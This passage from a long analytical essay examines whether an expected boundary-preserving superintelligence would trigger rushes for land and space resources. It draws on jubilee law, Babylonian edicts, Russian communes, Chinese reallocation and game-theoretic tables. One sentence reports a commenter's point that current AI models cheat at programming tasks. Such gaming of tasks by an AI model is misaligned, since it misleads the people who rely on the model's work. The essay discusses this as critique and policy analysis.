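The economic reply comes mainly from the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Saul Levmore, whose views Nash summarises. Kaplow argued in 1986 that governments should treat a change in the law like any other risk. Nobody compensates a shopkeeper when a competitor opens across the street, and the shopkeeper plans accordingly. If owners expect the government to protect them from new laws, they have no reason to plan for them and will keep building what the government is likely to ban. In Brazil, they will keep clearing forest. Levmore allows an exception where the people who would lose could otherwise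 block a better law. That exception could apply widely in treaty talks, since every major power can walk out.

Nash partly agrees with the reply. Preparing for a new law is useful when it means polluting less, but people who know exactly how the government will hand out rights will prepare by taking more, which is harmful.

The reply is convincing for anything people take after a clear warning, because they know the risk and denying them the gain isn't a punishment. It is also fairly convincing for the months or years before a warning, if people could already see a freeze coming. It fails for 1960, because a rule nobody had imagined could not have deterred the army that seized the valley. Anyone who wants a baseline of 1959 therefore has to defend it as justice for the expelled families. A couple who bought a house in 2026 from a seller with good papers should get compensation, preferably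 from the seller, if the seller turns out to have taken the land in the rush.

### The records an earlier date needs

How well a past date works depends on the evidence of who held what on that day. For their 2023 control date, South Atlantic officials wanted to count only boats that had reported their catches, but 54% of the vessels in the reporting programme had reports missing. They set the cutoff for reports at 5 December, three days before the control date, so that captains who heard the news could not send in late ones. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *SAFMC Update and Liaison Report March 2024* (2024) explains that they also had no permit data after 2020 because of problems with the electronic permit system.

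The EU had an easier job because satellites photograph forests all the time. But someone still has to decide whether a patch of trees in a 2020 image was natural forest or a plantation, and the image doesn't show who owned it. Paper records name an owner but may be false. Brazilians call land fraud *grilagem*, from the word for cricket, because forgers are said to have shut new deeds in a box of crickets until they looked old.

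To use an earlier date for holdings, an AI would need a map showing who controlled each place on that date and some account of how each holding had changed hands since. The second is harder, because forced and voluntary sales can leave identical paperwork.

Governments could make this easier by copying their registers every year, long before anyone proposes a freeze, and depositing the copies where neither they nor their rivals can alter them. Nash notes that collecting more data than necessary costs a little extra but avoids revealing which data will matter. If Ash and Birch had each deposited a copy every January since 2015, a tribunal could use any of those years as the baseline without trusting either government's version. The copies would still leave out herders and families who never appeared in a register, so somebody would have to record their use of the land while people who remember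 it are alive.

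## Periodic redistribution, from the biblical jubilee to village land communes

Under almost all of these baselines, whoever ends up with a plot keeps it permanently unless they choose to give it up. Some societies have instead redistributed land periodically, or cancelled the debts that made people sell it. A state that expects to give up a valley in a redistribution ten years from now has less reason to seize it today.

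### The fiftieth year

Under Leviticus 25, the Israelites were to hold a jubilee every fiftieth year, when farmland went back to the families that had originally held it. A family in need could sell its land before then, but only for a price based on the harvests left until the jubilee, because "it is really the number of harvests that the person sells you" (US Catholic bishops' conference translation).

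Suppose each harvest from a field is worth 10 shekels of silver after costs. The land lies fallow every seventh year, so a family that sells just after a jubilee is selling 42 harvests, for 420 shekels. Thirty years later only 16 harvests are left, and the price is 160. At the start of the forty-fifth year it is 40.

The sale was in effect a lease. Bible Gateway's *The Sabbath Year and the Year of Jubilee (Leviticus 25)*, following the biblical scholar Jacob Milgrom, explains that a relative could also end it early by paying the buyer for the remaining crops. Houses in walled towns were an exception. The seller had a year to buy the house back, and after that the buyer kept it permanently.

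The jubilee still depends on a baseline date. Every fifty years, it restores the division of land that the Bible places after the Israelites' conquest of Canaan, so the Canaanites get nothing back. Because the baseline is fixed, a family gets the same field whether it has grown to thirty people or shrunk to three.

There is no good evidence that anyone ever carried out a jubilee. The Bible doesn't describe one taking place, and later rabbis held that the law had lapsed when some of the tribes went into exile. There is better evidence for the seventh-year fallow. The first book of Maccabees, for example, attributes a food shortage during a siege in the second century BC to the fallow.

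### Lending before the seventh year

Deuteronomy 15 requires a more frequent reset, in which creditors cancel the debts of fellow Israelites every seventh year. A lender who expects five equal yearly repayments on a loan of 100 gets all of it back if the next cancellation is six years away, but only 40 if it is two years away. Lenders therefore have a reason to stop lending as the cancellation approaches. Verse 9 warns them not to refuse a poor neighbour for this reason, but relies on their consciences.

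That apparently wasn't enough. According to the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around AD 200, the sage Hillel saw that people were refusing to lend and created a document called the *prozbul* (the passage is reproduced in Sefaria's *History of the Prosbul*). In it, the lender declares before named judges that he may collect any debt owed to him whenever he wishes, and the judges or witnesses sign below. The loan survived because the release did not cancel debts that a lender had handed over to a court.

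The prozbul made it safe to lend to the poor again, but a borrower whose lender had one got no release. The third-century rabbi Samuel called the prozbul an insolence of the judges and said he would abolish it if he could. It is unclear how many lenders used it. Some lenders did try to get around the release. In a loan note from the reign of Nero, found in a cave near the Dead Sea, the borrower promises to repay even in a year of release.

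### Cancellation without a calendar

Mesopotamian kings were cancelling debts and reversing land sales more than a thousand years earlier, often when they took the throne and at other times as they chose. Brewminate, a history website, points out that creditors can plan more easily for a predictable amnesty. If amnesties are irregular, creditors don't know which year to stop lending, though they can still charge more for the risk.

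Lenders tried to evade these amnesties too. In the seventeenth century BC, King Ammi-saduqa of Babylon cancelled ordinary loans of grain and silver but not advances for trade, which gave lenders a reason to disguise ordinary loans as trade advances. His edict banned this and made lenders who did it pay six times the sum. Anyone who had used force to collect a cancelled debt after a stated date had to refund the payment or be put to death. Lenders still found arrangements that the edicts didn't cover.

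Moore (2020), in *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period*, identifies a clay tablet from Larsa, in what is now southern Iraq, as the first known edict ordering people to return land. The tablet's first editor had taken it for a text used in training scribes. It names King Rim-Sin, who ruled around 1800 BC and issued at least three such edicts. Buyers had to give back houses, orchards and fields, apparently because rich merchants had been buying up neighbouring plots cheaply. But someone who had bought a ruin and built a house on it could hand over another ruin instead, so people could build on land they had bought without fear of losing the house.

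Unlike the jubilee, these edicts are documented in surviving contracts. Iddin-Amurrum bought a house for 66 shekels in the twentieth year of Rim-Sin's reign. Five years later, after an edict, he gave the seller's sons 16 shekels and kept the house. In another case he seems to have paid the full price a second time. The edicts were therefore enforceable enough that buyers paid to escape them, but the merchants kept some of the land. The edicts applied only to earlier sales, so at least one seller and buyer recorded that their contract came after the king's order.

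### Counting heads in Russian villages

After the Russian Empire freed its serfs in 1861, village communes in much of the empire owned the peasants' land and assigned each household narrow strips scattered across the fields. The village assembly could order a *repartition*, a fresh division of the strips, by a two-thirds vote. Some communes did this every three years and others never did. An 1893 law limited general repartitions to one every twelve years, though communes could make smaller adjustments in between.

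*Traditional Institutions and the Limits to Land Titling Reforms in Russia* (Vasilenok, 2025) uses a local census from 1910–11 to study 2,521 communes in Simbirsk, a province on the Volga. About 42% gave each household land according to how many men and boys then lived there. Another 57% used the number of males recorded in the tax census of 1857–59, so a repartition changed which strips a household held but not the size of its share. Only twenty communes counted women and girls.

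When land is divided by a count of current residents, large families get more of it. About a tenth of the communes that used this method set age limits, which Vasilenok interprets as a way to stop households from getting land for infants who were likely to die. Under the old census, no household could gain land by having more sons, but the division ignored fifty years of births and deaths. In the village of Rovnoye, in neighbouring Samara province, the two methods had almost equal numbers of supporters. Neither side could get two-thirds of the votes, so the village failed to agree on a repartition two years in a row.

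### A way out of the next repartition

In November 1906 Pyotr Stolypin's government let households take private title to their strips, which exempted the land from any later repartition. A household could take title, for free, to as much land as an immediate repartition would give it. If it held more than that, it could buy the excess for less than the market price.

This rewarded people who were about to lose land. If two of a family's sons had died since the last count, the family held more land than the next count would give it, so it had good reason to get a title first. Peasants surveyed at the time reported that such families were especially keen to get titles, as were widows, the elderly and migrants. Some people came back from as far away as San Francisco to claim a plot and sell it. Each title also left less land for everyone else to share, and sometimes whole villages titled their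 land to protect themselves.

About 700,000 households left their communes in the first two years, and roughly two million had left by 1915. Some of the early ones had probably wanted to leave for years. But the pattern fits a pre-freeze rush in a society used to resets, with people hurrying to make their current share permanent before the next count could reduce it.

Most peasants stayed in the commune, and the method of counting seems to have influenced their choice.

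| Whom the commune counted | Communes | Plots titled by 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Males living there now | 1,044 | 12.6% |
| Males in the 1857–59 census, with repartitions since 1861 | 642 | 24.5% |
| Males in the 1857–59 census, no repartitions since 1861 | 793 | 18.4% |

After adjusting for family size, soil, literacy and other differences, Vasilenok finds that communes counting current residents had titling rates about 7 percentage points lower than those that repartitioned by the old census. Her explanation is that repartition by the current count gave families with many sons and little land a way to get more land, which they needed because hardly any households hired farm workers. These communes also had the smallest share of households with no communal land.

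To check that the method of counting was the cause, Vasilenok used local droughts in the 25 years before each commune's last repartition. These droughts could have changed family sizes and so pushed villages towards a new count. The result held, but it would be less reliable if droughts also affected titling in another way, such as by leaving a village poorer for decades.

### What did the repartitions cost?

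Critics of the commune usually argue that peasants won't improve land they may lose. In *The Stolypin Reform and Agricultural Productivity in Late Imperial Russia*, Castañeda Dower and Markevich (2017) tested how the reform affected grain yields in 45 provinces between 1905 and 1914. The reform let peasants take title to their land and exchange their scattered strips for a single plot. Many households took title without consolidating their strips. Shortages of surveyors and slow officials delayed the reform more in some provinces than in others, which helped to separate its effects from differences in the kind of peasant who applied.

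Titling alone lowered yields. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of new titles (a typical difference between provinces) reduced the harvest by about 52 kg per hectare, compared with an average of 770 kg. A similar increase in the number of households that consolidated their strips along with the rest of their village raised yields by about 180 kg per hectare. A farmer with a single plot could choose his own crops and use machines, while one with titled strips still had to plant and harvest when his neighbours did.

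So the scattered strips seem to have held back farming more than the threat of repartition did, but this is only a short-run result. The twelve-year minimum already protected modest improvements, and the data end in 1914, too early to show the benefits of orchards or drainage meant to last decades. Castañeda Dower and Markevich suspect that yields fell because getting a title was difficult and expensive, but their evidence is weak.

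The commune also kept people in place, because a household that left for good lost its land without compensation. *Property rights, land liquidity, and internal migration* (Chernina, Castañeda Dower and Markevich, 2014) examines whether titles changed this. It compares migration to Siberia and northern Kazakhstan from 41 provinces where repartition was common with migration from nine where it was rare or absent, before and after the 1906 titling reform. Total migration rose from about 15,000 households a year to 40,000. In a summary of the study, *Property Rights and Internal Migration*, Castañeda Dower and Markevich attribute 160,000 of the 441,000 household moves after the reform to the reform.

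That is 36% of them. A separate estimate, based on how many households took titles, attributes about 18% of migration to being able to sell land. The lower figure is safer because most of the nine comparison provinces lay along the empire's western edge, so anything else that encouraged migration mainly from the interior would inflate the higher figure.

### Chinese villages

China broke up its collective farms in the early 1980s, but villages kept ownership of the land and their leaders could reallocate it. They did this partly to adjust for births, deaths and marriages. Some also used reallocation to reward or punish farmers over grain quotas and taxes, which would be harder to do on a fixed schedule like the jubilee's.

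Farmers usually didn't know when they would lose a plot. In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002) used how long households had held their plots to estimate this risk for nearly 2,900 plots in 31 north-eastern villages. The typical plot had an 11% chance of being taken each year. They compared the risk with farmers' use of two kinds of fertiliser. Organic fertiliser, mostly manure and plant waste, improves the soil for four or five years, while chemical fertiliser works for a single season.

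Where the risk of losing a plot was 10% higher, farmers used nearly 4% less organic fertiliser but not detectably less chemical fertiliser. This is persuasive evidence that the risk itself discouraged investment, because farmers who were merely poorer or less skilled would probably have used less of both. But organic fertiliser adds little to the harvest. Jacoby and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing farmers their plots for fifteen or thirty years would raise the value of a typical plot by less than 1%.

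Leight (2013), in *Reallocating wealth*, found much larger losses, with a higher chance of losing a plot reducing both inputs and production by around one standard deviation. Jacoby and colleagues counted only the harvest lost because farmers used less organic fertiliser, so they may have missed other ways that insecure tenure lowers production. Their estimate is probably better treated as a minimum.

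Expecting a land reallocation can also keep people in their village. Giles and Mu (2014), in *Village Political Economy, Land Tenure Insecurity, and the Rural to Urban Migration*, found that villagers who expected one the following year were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave to work elsewhere.

China has since moved away from resets. Most current thirty-year contracts date from the late 1990s, and the government is extending them for another thirty years as they expire. During a contract, villages may readjust plots only in special cases such as natural disasters, and only with a two-thirds vote and official approval. A family could therefore keep its plot from 1998 until 2058, however many children it has. This gives farmers security, but it in effect makes the late 1990s a baseline date, and people born since then depend on land they inherit or can rent.

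### How much would a reset reduce the rush?

Suppose the governments setting up a boundary-preserving AI announce that it will redistribute the land some years after the freeze. If the reset comes after T years, land taken just before the freeze keeps this share of its permanent value, where *r* is the discount rate:

1 − 1/(1 + *r*)ᵀ

If a reset instead happens with probability *h* each year, after the harvest, the share is *r*/(*r* + *h*). The table assumes a 5% discount rate and two equal rivals competing, as in the contest model, for free land worth 100.

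| Reset after the freeze | Value of the land taken | Two rivals spend |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 50 |
| After 50 years | 91 | 46 |
| 2% chance each year | 71 | 36 |
| After 10 years | 39 | 19 |
| 10% chance each year | 33 | 17 |

A jubilee would barely reduce the rush, because fifty years is far away. A reset after ten years would cut spending on the rush by more than half, but it would also discourage improvements. Suppose draining a field costs 30 and adds 4 to its income every year. With permanent title the extra income is worth 80, so the holder drains the field. If resets come every ten years, draining is worthwhile only right after a reset. If there is a 10% chance of a reset each year, the extra income is worth only about 27, so draining is never worthwhile.

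Compensation could prevent most of this harm, as the rule about ruins in Larsa did. If the next holder has to pay for the drains, the current holder can dig them at any time. Some Russian communes had similar arrangements. The AI would need to value improvements fairly and charge holders who strip the timber or exhaust the soil just before a reset.

### Designing a reset for an AI

A fixed interval between resets lets people plan, but lenders hold back as the known date approaches, and land is most worth grabbing just after it. With a random interval, no year is better for grabbing land than another, but a family can't know whether it will be farming the same field next spring. A compromise would guarantee holders their land for ten or twenty years after each reset, then draw the date of the next one by lot.

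Some things are easier to reset than others. Moving a town's inhabitants every fifty years would be cruel, and moving a national border could start the conflicts the AI is meant to prevent. The AI could leave homes and borders alone and reset grazing rights, mining income or compute allowances. It could also limit resets to things nobody holds yet, much as some proposals would release resources in space in stages.

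Someone then has to decide who counts. Suppose Ash has three million people and Birch two million, and the AI will divide 100 plots by population. Ash gets 60. If Ash gives citizenship to another million people before the count, it gets 67. Ash could also raise its share by driving people out of Birch, which is far worse. Using an old census would remove both incentives, but it would fix the shares as firmly as a baseline date does. The AI could instead let births and deaths change the shares while ignoring migration and changes of citizenship after the announcement. It would still have to count people a government had expelled.

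The last choice is who can cancel a reset. In Rovnoye, a repartition needed two-thirds of the votes, so a deadlock left everyone with the land they had. If the reset happens automatically unless two-thirds vote to stop it, a deadlock favours the people who are due to receive land. Votes should also be counted per person rather than per plot, or the largest holders could cancel every reset.

Letting people waive the reset individually would be risky, because a landlord or lender could demand a waiver from everyone who needed a field or a loan, and the poorest would sign first. Iddin-Amurrum's payments are a better model, since he paid only after the edict had given the sellers a claim to their land. The AI could likewise let people sell their share after a reset but refuse to enforce any earlier promise to give it up.

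## Would an expected boundary-preserving superintelligence intensify races for resources?

Nearly everything that nobody holds yet is beyond the Earth. In July 2026 *AI 2040*, the scenario that recommends Plan A for chips, came out with an epilogue and a supplement about who should get space. In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim to part of it. A LessWrong user, UmamiCuboid, estimates each claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Owners can sell their claims for assets on Earth, so people who were rich before advanced AI can buy other people's galaxies and keep them permanently. The supplement suggests that a superintelligence aboard each space probe might then protect everyone's property.

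A boundary-preserving superintelligence would protect boundaries on the largest possible scale. People who expect one may start grabbing resources now, but they may also stop fearing what happens if they fall behind.

### Why people might grab more

One critic of the epilogue argues that if people expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, each of them does best by accumulating as much as possible first, so they will take reckless bets, cut corners, and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement raises a similar worry that people who expect bargaining power to decide who gets what will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of working together to reduce the danger.

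The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose people put a fraction *s* of all claims up for sale, and one buyer supplies a fraction *w* of the money spent on them. That buyer then gets

share of space bought = *s* × *w*

If people sell half of all claims to space and a billionaire supplies 1% of the money spent on them, the billionaire gets 0.5% of space. Doubling that fortune before advanced AI arrives would roughly double the share.

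The critic points out that even someone who owns a whole galaxy could benefit from more, because energy can eventually be turned into computation and years of life. An owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as an owner of one. Few people plan that far ahead, but those who do, or who want to fill space with whatever they value most, would never have a reason to stop accumulating.

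States could also compete for advantage. The AI proposed in Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would block early claims to space, which removes one reason to rush. But Neyman also suggests that the AI could settle ambiguities in its rules by working out a fair bargain among the world powers, in proportion to their power. A government that expected this would have a reason to build up its power first, even if the rules protected every existing border. Neyman adds that the wording would need to be more precise, and it would be safer to leave power out of it.

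### Will today's property still count?

*On owning galaxies* makes the best case that grabbing now would be pointless. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A superintelligence that cared nothing for people would likewise take everything, regardless of what they legally owned. One that did care about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

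Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, defended a middle possibility in the comments. Developers already train AI systems to follow a written specification, which includes serving their users and obeying the law. If a superintelligence followed such a specification, the new economy could grow out of the old one and money could keep its value. The people in charge would mostly be rich, and nobody would have time to design a replacement. Another commenter objected that current models still cheat at programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed their specifications.

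The middle possibility is the relevant one for a boundary-preserving AI, because its builders would design it to protect holdings. *On owning galaxies* gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will succeed in building such an AI, but it doesn't show that grabbing would be useless if someone did. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that today's wealth will count still has a tenth of the full incentive to grab, which is a large incentive when a galaxy is at stake.

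In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander doubts that present inequality would last. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax away the fortunes of immortal, unemployed plutocrats. He also notes that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so ordinary people might settle worlds where they never met anyone richer than themselves. But a boundary-preserving AI could block the tax. Its rules would have to specify whether a democratic tax on a holding counts as a violation, and the owners of large fortunes would have a strong interest in the answer.

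His later essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, argues that rushing is a mistake even if property survives. He regards a future in which a few oligarchs own everything as a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and plenty for everyone. Even then, he expects some oligarchs to give away part of their wealth, so the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in somebody else's galaxy. He would rather people spent these years doing something that future historians will admire.

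This is good advice for a well-paid engineer who is afraid of ending up poor. It is less likely to persuade someone who wants to own more than everyone else, or a government that fears its rival will control the galaxy.

### Is there time to take anything?

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a small head start in space could be decisive. Its main example is a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids, turn the material into panels, and use their power to mine more, so growth would be slow at first and then extremely fast. In one published plan, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year project.

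After four years of this growth, the first builder's panels would cover about eighty times their original area. If the project began with $500 million, a rival who noticed it then would have to spend about $40 billion to catch up. The first builder might also briefly disguise the work as ordinary asteroid mining, although the essay gives this only a 20% chance of success.

The essay estimates that construction will begin between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years. Its author concedes in the comments that this range is a subjective opinion. One reader compares the gap between today's research and a self-replicating factory in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing that gap quickly would take a project larger than Apollo, and such a project would be hard to hide.

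Whether a rush is possible therefore depends on which holdings the AI counts. If it protects only what people physically occupy in space, almost nobody could take anything before a freeze in the next few years. But if money can buy claims in space later, people can start the rush today by accumulating money on Earth.

Governments could also divide space on paper quickly. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to split the Americas within fifteen months of Columbus's return, when they had no maps and no agreement that he had found a new continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as their territory, but the powers that wrote it could agree to replace it. Two governments that expected an AI to enforce whatever treaty was in effect on the freeze date would have a reason to sign one in a hurry.

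### How a guarantee could calm a race

Some of the race for resources would happen even if nobody expected a freeze. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that once self-replicating industry exists, everyone who has it will expand as fast as possible, because even a year's delay could leave them hopelessly behind. Fear also drives the race to build superintelligence. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argues that China's leaders would accept a deal because losing that race could cost them their power or even their lives.

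An AI that protected the losers would remove much of this fear. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses an example to show how much a guarantee could be worth. The United States and China each have 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Both governments care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A government with a chance *p* of winning then values the gamble at

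*p* × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − *p*) × log₁₀(1) = 4*p*

This is as good as having 10⁴ᵖ units for certain. At even odds (p = 0.5), that is 100 units, while an equal split would give each side 5,000.

The formula also shows why a country might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future to a one-in-five chance of all of it. With *p* at 0.2, the gamble is worth about 6 units, compared with 2,000 for the guaranteed fifth. The size of the gap depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude. If governments valued units by their square root, the gamble would be worth about 430, still far less than 2,000. But a government that wanted to fill the universe with its own ideology might value every unit equally, in which case the two options would be worth almost the same to it.

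Forethought also shows that the gains from a deal are expected to shrink as the parties learn who is ahead, so both sides should prefer an early deal. At even odds, giving each side the least it would accept would leave 98% of all resources. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the remainder falls to 60%, and at 99% it falls to 9%.

But the same arithmetic gives each side a reason to race before the talks. At even odds, either side would accept as little as 1% of the total, while a side with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91%. If governments expect to negotiate next year, every advantage they gain this year improves their terms. An early deal reduces racing only if it is somewhat unexpected or if the split doesn't depend on who is ahead.

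### Two effects in one table

An invented example puts the two effects side by side. Ash and Birch each have a homeland worth 50, and free land worth 100 lies between them. Racing for the free land costs 10. If neither country races, they divide it equally and each ends up with 100 in total. The governments might have any of four expectations:

- In ordinary times, a country that races must also spend 60 on guarding what it claims. If both race, each gets half the free land.
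- In a winner-takes-all race, a country that races alone gets everything, including its rival's homeland. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.
- An AI will protect whatever each country holds at the freeze. A lone racer gets all the free land but can't touch the other's homeland. If both race, they get half the free land each.
- An AI will protect the homelands and divide the free land equally, whatever anyone has claimed.

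The table shows what a country can expect to end up with.

| Expectation | Rival holds back: hold back / race | Rival races: hold back / race | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 100 / 80 | 50 / 30 | −20 |
| Winner takes all | 100 / 190 | 0 / 90 | 90 |
| AI protects holdings at the freeze | 100 / 140 | 50 / 90 | 40 |
| AI divides free land equally | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 | −10 |

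In ordinary times neither country races. If they learn that an AI will protect whatever they hold at the freeze, they no longer have to guard their claims, so each gains 40 by racing and a race begins.

The same announcement has the opposite effect on countries already in a winner-takes-all race. The loser now keeps its homeland, so the gain from racing falls from 90 to 40. They still race, but they would probably take fewer risks to win. Dividing the free land equally removes the reason to race in both situations.

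This works only if the countries trust the guarantee. Suppose they think there is a chance *c* that the AI will divide the land equally as promised, and that otherwise the winner will take all. The gain from racing is then

90 × (1 − *c*) − 10 × *c* = 90 − 100*c*

Countries hold back only if *c*, their trust that the AI will keep its promise, is above 90%. The threshold is so high because racing reduces a country's payoff by little compared with what the country could lose by holding back. If racing reduced the payoff by 40, for example because inspectors made it hard to hide, 60% would be enough. But no amount of trust would end the race under a rule that protects holdings at the freeze, since racing leaves a country better off whether or not the AI keeps its promise.

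### Who would keep the promise?

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* doubts that such promises would last, because parties have often broken deals once they became stronger. Reputation and sanctions would matter little to a country that could take everything.

Forethought considers several ways around this. The two sides could grow at the same rate, so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal safely, though one might secretly develop decisive technology. Each could hand some of its decisions to AI systems programmed to punish violations by either side. Or they could jointly build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the agreement.

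The joint force closely resembles a boundary-preserving AI. In the past, nobody dared to build a world police force because whoever captured it could have ruled the world. An AI whose goals both sides had designed and checked might be much harder to capture. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods could work, but thinks officials might find them too strange or untested to approve.

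However, an AI can enforce a promise only once it is running. Until then, a country that pulls ahead can still refuse to switch it on or demand different instructions. The deal is therefore most at risk during the rush itself. Starting the AI with a narrow job, such as protecting homelands, might shorten that period, because the parties could decide later how to divide space. But they would need to rule out any reward for claims made in the meantime.

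### Giving people nothing to fight over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, considered this problem in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed a superintelligence that would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. One of his aims was to give people alive today no reason to fight over the *initial dynamic*, the process that the programmers set running. If the AI would consult everyone's wishes the same way no matter who built it, nobody would gain much by building it first.

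A reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* applies a similar idea to the two leading powers, arguing that the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to produce a joint "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good".

Both proposals would require a lot from the AI. People propose boundary-preserving AI largely because they doubt that anyone can specify what is good, or that rival governments would trust each other's attempts to do so. Programmers would also have to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them, and rivals could fight over those choices.

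Yudkowsky's aim is still useful for a more modest AI. Its builders can check whether a proposed rule would let anyone get a larger share by acting differently between now and the freeze. A rule that protects holdings at the freeze fails this test badly. A retroactive date does much better for land on Earth, if people believe it won't be changed. Space has hardly any earlier holdings to protect, so equal shares are the obvious candidate there.

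### Equal shares that nobody can sell

Equal shares of space remove the reward for claiming it early, but if people can sell their shares, there is still a reward for getting rich. Forethought compares three arrangements. If governments auction space, twice as much money buys twice as many stars, so the incentive to accumulate money beforehand is strongest. Auctions avoid a rush to build up a record of past use, but only by making money matter more. If governments give everyone a tradable claim, existing wealth matters less, because the claims may be most of the wealth in the economy. If people can't transfer their claims, money can't buy space.

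The epilogue's critic favours the last of these, a ban on selling a claim, using it as collateral, or leasing it for a thousand years. Many countries already ban organ sales, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The supplement suggests a milder rule, a waiting period before people may sell.

The critic and Forethought both cite Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold cheaply, and a small group of insiders gained control of the companies.

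UmamiCuboid doubts that this would happen with space, because a ten-billionth of the reachable universe is worth so much that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. That is true only if owners hold out for a high price. If many wanted to sell, the price would fall to whatever buyers could pay, as it did in Russia. But the owners in *AI 2040* would be in a much stronger position than Russians were. The average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, so few would have to sell their claims to buy food.

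A complete ban would block some useful trades, such as selling a distant galaxy to someone who would use it in exchange for a modest, certain income. A cap might be a reasonable compromise. Forethought suggests people might commit no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim in early deals. If the same limit applied to all sales, *s* could never exceed 0.1, and even a buyer who supplied all the money would get only a tenth of space. Buyers might still trade money for political influence over how others used their shares, so the cap would need rules against that too.

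Equal shares also depend on how officials count people. Readers of the critic's post pointed out that people could clone themselves, or raise many loyal offspring, to collect more shares. The critic would treat all clones of a person as one owner. Counting everyone alive on a date before the announcement would be simpler, but people born later would then depend on gifts, so the AI would have to reserve something for them.

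UmamiCuboid objects more fundamentally that equal shares would give large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics, who might use AI to make sure they never changed their minds. Another reader replies that the likely alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values win, and that agreeing to live and let live has usually worked better. The reply is persuasive about the race, because any group that expected to be left out would have a strong reason to seize something first. But it doesn't address how the fanatics would treat people born on their worlds. The epilogue's ban on slavery and torture everywhere would prevent the worst abuses if anyone can define those terms well enough.

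The epilogue also sets aside 10% of resources to reward people for altruism rather than grabbing. The critic expects people to game this scheme and doubts that the hope of a prize would outweigh the fear of permanent inequality. The scheme would also need judges, and applicants would have a strong incentive to influence them.

### Releasing space in stages

The supplement also raises the possibility of handing out space a tenth at a time, with the first release now, the second after a century and the third in a thousand years. The critic would release space by distance instead, starting with everything within 1,000 light years and adding another 1,000 light years to the radius each time, so the second release would cover seven times the volume of the first.

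If present wealth affects only the first 10%, people have a tenth as much to race for. Anyone who discounts the future at 5% a year would give the later stages little weight, since something that arrives in a century is worth less to them now than 1% of its eventual value. The delay also lets people correct mistakes between stages.

The weakness of staged release is that winning the first stage may help someone win the next. An owner who received 10% of space could use it to build more industry and weapons or develop better arguments, and then claim a larger part of the second release. The race for the first 10% would be nearly as intense as a race for everything. Staged release therefore works best if the rule for later stages ignores what people hold by then, for instance by dividing each stage equally.

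Leaving the later rule open is riskier. Forethought discusses a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. A side that has pulled ahead by then will get better terms, so both may start racing as the talks approach, and the original deal might collapse.

Countries may accept temporary rules more readily than permanent ones. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, talks on permanent ones started after five years, and the permanent ones took effect four years later. The temporary start helped bring other countries in. But Intelsat's members had much less to gain from a last-minute grab than countries waiting for a new division of the galaxy would.

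### Nightwatchmen on probes

Any division of space would need to be enforced, and distance makes that difficult. If someone conquered a settled galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would be reluctant to send an army. Forethought therefore develops the supplement's suggestion that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a nightwatchman superintelligence.

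The nightwatchman would remain the strongest power in whatever colony the probe founded. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, from attempting anything that could destroy the universe, and from creating suffering on an enormous scale. It would also stop further probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of it. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves however they liked.

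It could also prevent a wasteful race between the probes themselves. If the first probe to reach a star gets to keep it, everyone has a reason to launch faster and in greater numbers. In the worst case, they might consume whole stars for fuel, and the future would belong to whoever cared most about expanding. The economist Robin Hanson called this "burning the cosmic commons" in 1998. Forethought thinks it is unclear how much such a race could waste, because nobody knows whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly.

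Nightwatchmen alone wouldn't end this race. If they protected whoever arrived first, they could make it worse, because colonists would no longer need to save anything for defence. To end the race, nightwatchmen would have to enforce a limit on speed or launches, or a division of the stars that didn't depend on who arrived first. Forethought proposes such rules and also suggests delaying launches until people have had time to choose the rules carefully.

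The proposal has serious drawbacks. If every nightwatchman had the same flaw, every colony would be in danger at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk, but each added design would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The nightwatchmen might also have to monitor every large factory. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow set of rules.

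They also come too late to affect much of the rush. A nightwatchman can stop a race between probes in 2060, but not a race between companies and governments in 2027 over who will own them. Only the rule for dividing space can stop the earlier race, and people would have to know and trust that rule in advance.

### What people are doing now

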